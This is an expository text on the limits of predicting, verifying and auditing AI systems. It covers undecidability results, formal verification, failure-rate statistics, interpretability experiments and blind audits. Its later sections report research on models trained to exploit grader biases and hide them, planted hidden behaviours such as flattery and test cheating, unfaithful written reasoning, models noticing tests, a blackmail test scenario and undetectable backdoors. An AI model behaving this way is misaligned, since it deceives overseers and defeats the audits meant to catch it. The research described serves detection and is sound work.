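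Even if a neural network's computation were irreducible, someone could still predict its output by running a copy. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text, so someone who has the weights, the exact input and the random numbers can find out what the model will write before it writes it. They can't have the exact input in advance if an AI agent is going to negotiate by email, because its later inputs are replies that other people have not yet written.

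Some irreducible systems can also be predicted in less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single label, and searched for a simpler rule that correctly predicted the labels. For Rule 146, whose output looks random, they labelled a block of three cells 1 if all three were black and 0 otherwise. The labels follow Rule 128, under which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1, so any finite stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends and disappears. They found simplifications of some kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

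One of their results, a very modest one, is that the pattern 01010 can occur in the first row of Rule 110 but never afterwards. This is almost no help in predicting what the system will do, but safety engineers often want this kind of result, which rules out a particular bad outcome.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues from such cases that irreducibility is a misleading picture of nature, because unpredictability depends on the level of description. The motion of air molecules in a room is chaotic, but their pressure obeys the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$. This is true of gases, but other systems may have no simple description at any level, or may have one only at a level people don't care about.

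### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that mathematics makes AI systems unverifiable in principle. They usually rely on two theorems about computer programs. The first concerns the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose a program $H$ could always determine whether a given program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program $G$ that runs $H$ on $G$ itself, loops forever if $H$ outputs "stops", and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". $H$ would be wrong about $G$ either way, so $H$ cannot exist.

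Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to program behaviour in general. It covers any property that depends on what a program computes, rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, if a checker could tell whether any input would make a program print a forbidden word, it could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether program $A$ stops, one could write a new program that runs $A$ with its output hidden and then prints the word, and run the checker on it. The new program would print the word exactly when $A$ stops.

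In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard of alignment, unless the standard is trivial. They recommend building systems from operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned, and forcing every system to stop after a finite number of steps, rather than concluding that safety is unprovable.

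Both theorems show that no single method works for all programs, but neither makes any particular network unpredictable. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that only prints "0" will never print the forbidden word. A network with fixed weights is also much more limited than an arbitrary program. Each output takes a fixed number of operations, developers limit the length of inputs and answers, and the computer stores every number with a fixed number of digits. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and in principle one could try them all.

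*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can decide if any input makes a given transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produce a given output. No algorithm can do this for idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length and calculate with unlimited precision. The question becomes decidable if either the input length or the precision has a fixed limit. The proofs concern transformers that classify text rather than write it, but in both cases a limit on input length leaves only finitely many inputs to check.

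In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time. Checking that system may still take impossibly long, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that rewrites itself will keep a property it has now. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can permanently certify a truly general AI as safe.

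The point about change matters in practice because a proof about one version of a model does not apply to the next. But developers can freeze a version while they check it, or allow only the kinds of changes they can check. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. These sacrifices may be large, but a company could choose to make them, so the theorem does not determine how much safety a developer can prove about the systems it releases.

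### Checking a finite network

Trying every input is possible only in principle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads), the number of different inputs that are 1,000 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each atom had been a computer testing $10^{18}$ inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than $10^{116}$ by now. Most of the possible inputs are gibberish, but leaving those out would still leave too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each of 1,000 positions, there would be $10^{1{,}000}$ inputs.

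Formal verification avoids this by proving something about a whole range of inputs at once. The unit in the earlier example has a weight of 0.5 for income, in tens of thousands of euros, and −1 for missed payments. For applicants who earn between 30,000 and 40,000 euros and have missed at most one payment, the lowest possible result is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and the highest is 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2. This proves that the unit never outputs zero for these applicants, including those with incomes that nobody has tested.

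With more units, the ranges become too wide. The two-unit network in the previous section calculates $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$, and outputs $h_1 - 2h_2$. If $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from 0 to 1, then $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so the method only guarantees an output between −2 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because $h_2$ is large only when $h_1$ is also large. A verifier using this method could not prove that the output is never negative, although this is true. Such a method is sound, meaning it never certifies a false statement, but incomplete, meaning it fails to certify some true ones.

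Considering two cases separately solves the problem. If $a+b$ is at most 1, $h_2$ is zero and the output is $a+b$. Otherwise, the output is $2-a-b$. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1. But every unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could require $2^{300}$ cases. Good software eliminates most cases early, but it can't always do so. Sälzer and colleagues prove that for a broad class of transformers with limited precision, no algorithm can answer their question quickly in every instance. This result is stronger than the results on finding circuits, which depend on the widely held but unproven belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

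In practice, complete proofs are feasible mainly for small networks, or for narrow ranges around one input. For instance, a verifier might prove that slight changes in brightness cannot change how a network labels one photograph. All the transformer verification methods that Sälzer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 were incomplete.

Verification also needs an exact mathematical definition of the property being checked. In one example from their paper, a transformer should accept a text only if every key from a certain list is followed by a permitted value. Nobody has a comparable definition of "never gives dangerous advice". For a chatbot, engineers can more realistically verify the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that limits which files it may open. A proof about that code holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the engineers foresaw how file access could do harm.

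### Predicting results without predicting actions

Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not foresee every move, but they still expected it to win. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines it as becoming less confident about the exact actions of a sufficiently intelligent program and more confident about their final outcome. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this limit on predicting exact actions applies only to prediction "without machine aid", since programmers could always run a copy of the program.

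Chess ratings put a number on this kind of foresight. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $d$ points, the standard formula gives the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A chess engine rated 400 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.91 per game, and an 800-point advantage raises this to 0.99. The ratings are calculated entirely from the results of past games, so someone who can't play chess and has never seen the engine's code can still make this forecast. If two engines have equal ratings, the same person can't predict the moves or the winner.

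The forecast also depends on knowing the engine's goal. If people are unsure of a capable system's goal, they can infer from its competence only that it will probably achieve that goal. People can also predict the result without knowing how the system will reach it. A chess engine can only move pieces, but a trading program meant to raise profits might do so in a way its owner would never have allowed.

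### Failure rates

Predicting the total number of failures over many uses requires even less insight into the system. Suppose a system fails independently in an average of one in 1,000 uses. In $n$ uses with failure probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $np$, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that number, is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For a million uses, this gives 1,000 expected failures and a standard deviation of 31.6. The total has about a 95 per cent chance of falling within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number, which is between 938 and 1,062. The operator can therefore plan for roughly that many complaints without being able to predict which uses will fail.

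The operator has to learn the failure rate from tests, however, and for a good system the tests may find no failures at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

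$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent.

At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. If one test did fail, the bound would rise from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

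### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the uses. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher Mayo cites the econometrician Aris Spanos's criticism that machine learning assumes, without testing, that its data are independent and identically distributed. Mayo also describes a dispute over whether regulators should ask for explanations of black-box systems or for rigorous trials. One article in favour of trials compares AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which randomised trials have shown to be safe and effective, although there are competing explanations of how it works. Trials can give this kind of confidence only if the people and conditions in them resemble those in later use.

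Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 questions in English and finds no failures. The chatbot fails once in every 50 uses in another language, which accounts for 2 per cent of all uses. With 10 million uses a day, there would be 4,000 failures a day in that language alone, more than the supposed upper limit of 3,000. If the developer had drawn the questions at random from real use, about 200 would have been in that language, and the chance of finding no failures among them would have been about 2 per cent. Random sampling protects against differences between groups of users, but not against changes after the test, such as a new type of customer or an update to the model.

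Dependence between tests also weakens the bound. If the 10,000 questions are 1,000 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording does not affect the system's answers, the developer has only 1,000 independent tests. The bound is then 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day.

Dependence between uses has a different effect. It may leave the average unchanged while making the total much harder to foresee. If $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in any two uses, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always occur together, the standard deviation becomes

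$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}$$

With a million uses and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 between failures raises the standard deviation of the number of failures from about 32 to about 3,160, three times the average of 1,000. If $\rho = 1$, there are no failures 99.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise a million at once. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, so a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them. Similarly, the millions of orders that Knight Capital sent in 45 minutes all came from the same dormant function, so they were not independent errors.

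The calculation also fails when people deliberately search for failures. A user who finds one input that gets around a chatbot's safeguards can enter it thousands of times and publish it, even if ordinary users would rarely type it. An examiner with full access to the weights can't always find such inputs first because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviours in a model that no efficient examination can detect.

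### Systems with one property but not another

Transparency, predictability and auditability can each occur without at least one of the others. The credit models in this table are hypothetical.

| System | What people have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | The complete rule, in eight cases | A known way to find distant cells of the centre column without a long simulation |
| Large language model with published weights | Access to every weight | An understanding of most of what the weights do |
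| Strong chess engine against a weak opponent | A reliable forecast of the result | A forecast of the moves |
| Gas in a closed container | A simple law for the pressure | A forecast of any one molecule's path |
| Paracetamol | Evidence from trials that it is safe and effective | An agreed explanation of how it works |
| Chatbot that passed 10,000 independent, representative tests | An upper bound on its failure rate | Knowledge of which uses will fail |
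| Secret credit model with complete decision records | The means to audit it against a limit on differences in approval rates | Any view of how it reaches decisions |
| Public points table that "must be fair" | Transparency, and a certain forecast for each applicant | A standard specific enough to audit |
| Knight Capital's trading software | Readable code, and enough evidence for regulators to establish a violation afterwards | Foresight of what it would do on the day |

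## Laboratory experiments on looking inside models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability run experiments to work out what a neural network's weights do. They record the network's internal activity, guess what some part of it represents, and change that part to see whether the output changes as expected. These experiments show how much people can explain about real models today, whatever the theoretical limits are.

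### Activations, features and probes

Every unit in a running network produces a number called an activation, such as the 0.5 that the credit unit in the first section produced for an applicant with one missed payment. Each layer of a language model produces thousands of activations for every token. A single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

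Suppose a network has only two units but must represent Texas, loans and poetry. It could use the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The first unit has the value −0.5 for both loans and poetry, so it can't distinguish them by itself, but the two units' values together identify the concept if only one concept is present. Researchers call a pattern of this kind a feature.

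If they already know which concept they are looking for, they can train a probe. They collect texts that involve the concept and texts that do not, record the activations $\mathbf{h}$ for each, and fit a formula that gives the first group higher scores:

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a probe to detect harmful requests in the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chatbot model. They trained it on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training prompts. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

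On the new collections, the probe had a 0.999 chance of giving a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model's activations therefore contain almost complete information about whether these prompts were harmful, but the probe does not show what the model does with that information. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, so a probe cannot find an aim that nobody has thought to look for.

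### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without a list of concepts. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is strongest and label it accordingly, for example as "Texas".

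A few such features detected harmful requests less robustly than a probe. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The best single feature could not separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on the new collections. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the best single feature and the probe. A probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new collections than one trained on the originals, so the rebuilt activations had also lost relevant information.

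The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had seemed promising.

The autoencoder did help the DeepMind team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, a member of the team, concludes from such results that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations for behaviour that nobody understands yet, but that simpler tools do better once researchers know which concept they want to detect or change.

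It is hard to measure how faithful these features are, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong features, just as a position on a map can be given correctly in terms of north-east and north-west even if the mapmaker used north and east.

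### A prompt traced from input to output

Features show what a model represents at one point in its calculation. To find out how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, researchers also have to learn how features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the model's ordinary units compute, and replace those units with its features. Because the imitation is imperfect, they add correction terms, called error nodes, so that the results exactly match the original model's for the prompt they are studying. Nobody can interpret these error nodes. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one token to another.

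In the resulting model, a feature's effect on a later feature is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The contributions from all earlier nodes add up to the later feature's input. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph and remove the weak ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or identified the state and then its capital.

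The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin", which raised the probability of the word "Austin". The other route connected Dallas directly to Austin.

Such a graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the California features. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had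 come only from the shortcut, this replacement should not have had that effect.

### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues subjectively estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they write, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how closely the substitute matches the original model without error nodes to correct it. For an 18-layer research model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test set was fairly difficult because it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

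Two further scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only the influence that goes from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. For one example prompt the scores were 0.80 and 0.61, so by the stricter measure 39 per cent of the influence passed through error nodes, which nobody could interpret. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports similar averages, 0.83 and 0.53, for two circuits about capital cities.

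Making a graph readable reduces this coverage. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

For some prompts, the graph omits the part of the computation that matters. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of features for text following the letter B. Picking out 1945 as the correct year depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, the model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. An auditor would particularly want to understand how a model handles prompts like this one, because attackers write them to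 be unusual.

### Models trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, followed Rudin's advice to design models to be understandable from the start. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

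The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance, which is evidence that the circuit was necessary for the task.

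One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention component uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value sets the closing mark.

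Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Before trying any very long lists, the researchers predicted from this mechanism that such a list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

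The sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. They worked through only three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, raises doubts about the search for circuits. It used small models trained on simple stories. One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" according to a person's name, and a circuit of about ten nodes was enough. The replicator then changed the task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search still assembled a new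 mechanism from the model's parts, a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

In a harder task, the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first of two people in the sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits had reproduced the model's answers on the original sentences by a different method. These results are evidence against the search procedure rather than sparse training itself.

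### Descriptions in ordinary language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic method that works on much larger models and describes their activations in ordinary sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One receives a set of activations and writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward in training.

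They tried this on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to treat such a figure as the share of the model's workings that the descriptions get right.

The descriptions often contain false statements. A description produced from a text about a Korean dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text. Further training did not make these errors less common. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

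The descriptions still led the researchers to a real fault while they were checking Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Long before the model switched languages, the descriptions mentioned the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and the researchers later found such examples in the data.

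They also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that usually ended in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related edits. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and when it did, the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

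### Written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. Anyone can inspect this text, but it is an output and may not match the calculation behind the answer. Researchers test whether it matches by changing something in the prompt. If this changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions the cause, the reasoning is not a faithful explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested what a model leaves unsaid by asking Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When they added a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description of its activations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and fed the change back into the model. Odd answers became more common. The researchers warn that the behaviour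 is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and other tasks could give very different rates of omission.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning was misleading rather than incomplete. The model started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate figure that would lead to it, but the written reasoning looked like a calculation working forwards to the answer.

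The omissions may also affect safety tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention any suspicion that the situation was a test. But the descriptions of its activations referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

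Nobody can directly check whether a model represents a situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this gave plausible results. They described the activations at 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned being under evaluation. The measure flagged tests more often than real use, and it flagged a test less often after they made it more realistic. This held even for conversations in which the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. The measure flagged two of 50 coding sessions from real use, both about designing evaluations.

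If a model can tell tests from real use, it may behave differently in the two, so a failure rate calculated from the tests could be wrong.

### Blind audits

To measure how often inspection misses a flaw, researchers need a model whose flaw someone already knows. In a blind auditing exercise, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential exercise of this kind in March 2025, using a model trained to have a hidden aim. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

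The model in that exercise had learned from fictional documents that the automatic graders used in training had certain biases, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it kept them secret when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced this model's workings, already knowing what the aim was. One feature represented the graders' biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when the same texts were not formatted as conversations. After writing a poem, the model often added a verse about the poem, because the documents had listed this as another of the graders' preferences. When the researchers suppressed the features for the biases, the probability of such an addition fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

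The chocolate habit, like the refusals in the earlier credit example, had two causes. The features for the biases contributed, but most of the effect came from other routes, which were active in recipes generally.

Human teams are slow and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it, and combined each way with two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was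 right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automatic testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
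| Changing activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the weights or activations, but they require more freedom than an ordinary chat window allows. An outside auditor without that freedom would be limited to the 35.5 per cent success rate. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since nine of them can be wrong.

White-box tools helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. For example, ordinary chat exposed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 investigations of such a model, and chat with a sparse autoencoder exposed it in eight. But forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model, exposed it in 15.

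After the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools lowered success by about four percentage points on average. On the hardest models, which combined this training with example conversations, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Training a model against a signal that inspectors rely on can make that signal less informative.

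The investigator agent was responsible for some of these failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence.

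White-box access had a larger advantage in other exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI investigators use their descriptions of activations to study the model from the 2025 exercise. These investigators were better at finding the cause of its behaviour than those with other tools, even without access to its training data. How the kinds of access compare therefore depends on the tool, the flaw and how the model acquired it.

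### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers know which flaws they planted in a model, so they can count how often a method misses them. If a method misses most planted flaws, nobody should rely on it alone to rule out natural ones. But a method that finds most planted flaws may still do badly on natural ones.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on one subject tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations. A flaw that develops gradually throughout training might be spread more widely. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than some natural ones, since the models in these exercises were trained not to disclose them, and a natural flaw may not be hidden. Opus 4.6's Russian answers were a natural flaw that anyone could see, and the researchers needed to look inside the model only to explain it.

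Researchers cannot calculate a detection rate from the natural flaws they find, because they do not know how many they have missed. They can calculate one by planting flaws themselves, but it applies only to the flaws they thought to plant.

### Whether inspection could certify a system

Lindsey and colleagues are more hopeful about inspection. They say their current method would very likely miss important computations, so a clean result should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. But they believe researchers can close this gap by working on the method's known limitations.

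Gao and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for their mechanisms in more capable systems. The other is to link a sparse model to an ordinary one and study only a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception. In an early test of such a link, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. They hope linking models this way could contribute to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

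Smith, Nanda and their colleagues at DeepMind doubt that sparse autoencoders and related methods will transform the field. They are not sure that a model contains a single true set of concepts. They continue to work on interpretability because an imperfect understanding can still help people find the cause of a strange failure or detect deception. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture.

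The detection rate that certification would require can be calculated. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a hidden flaw and $d$ the chance that an inspection finds it. If the inspection never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model still has a flaw after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+1-p}$$

Suppose that one model in ten has a flaw. The best overall detection rate in AuditBench was 58 per cent. At that rate, an inspection that finds nothing reduces the chance of a flaw from 10 to about 4.5 per cent. At 22.2 per cent, the average for the hardest models, the chance is still about 8 per cent. To reduce it to one in 1,000, the inspection would have to find about 99 per cent of flaws.

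Combining methods could raise the detection rate, but only if they miss different flaws. If two methods each find 58 per cent of flaws independently, together they find about 82 per cent, and the chance of a flaw after two clean results is about 2 per cent.

The tools in AuditBench differed in what they helped the agent find. The agent found models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations when it had summaries from the automatic testing program, compared with 17 when it had ordinary chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 60 of 64 investigations with ordinary chat and only 37 with the summaries.

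For now, the results favour treating inspection as one partial source of evidence. No method described here has come close to detecting 99 per cent of a varied set of hidden flaws, and nobody knows the detection rate for flaws that arise naturally. The small circuit for quotation marks suggests that certifying a narrow property is more realistic, but someone would first have to show that the circuit found is the one the model uses.

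## Experiments and surveys on what people do with explanations

Researchers can spend a day studying a single circuit inside a model, but a loan officer, a doctor or a rejected applicant may have only minutes and usually sees only what the system's designers chose to display. Several experiments have tested whether such displays help people predict a system's outputs and catch its mistakes.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

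Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model so simple that nobody could dispute its explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for typical apartments, so only the presentation differed.

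The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the numbers in the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so transparency made the model more predictable. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, even though copying the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

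The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model does not account for this unusual combination and adds 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction is far too high. Participants who could see the numbers corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. In both experiments, people who saw all eight numbers were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were the least accurate.

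The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the numbers did worse again when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

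The researchers themselves chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the model's numbers that it would overvalue bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped experts who were looking for a weakness but hampered laypeople who were trying to price an apartment.

### How to score a prediction test

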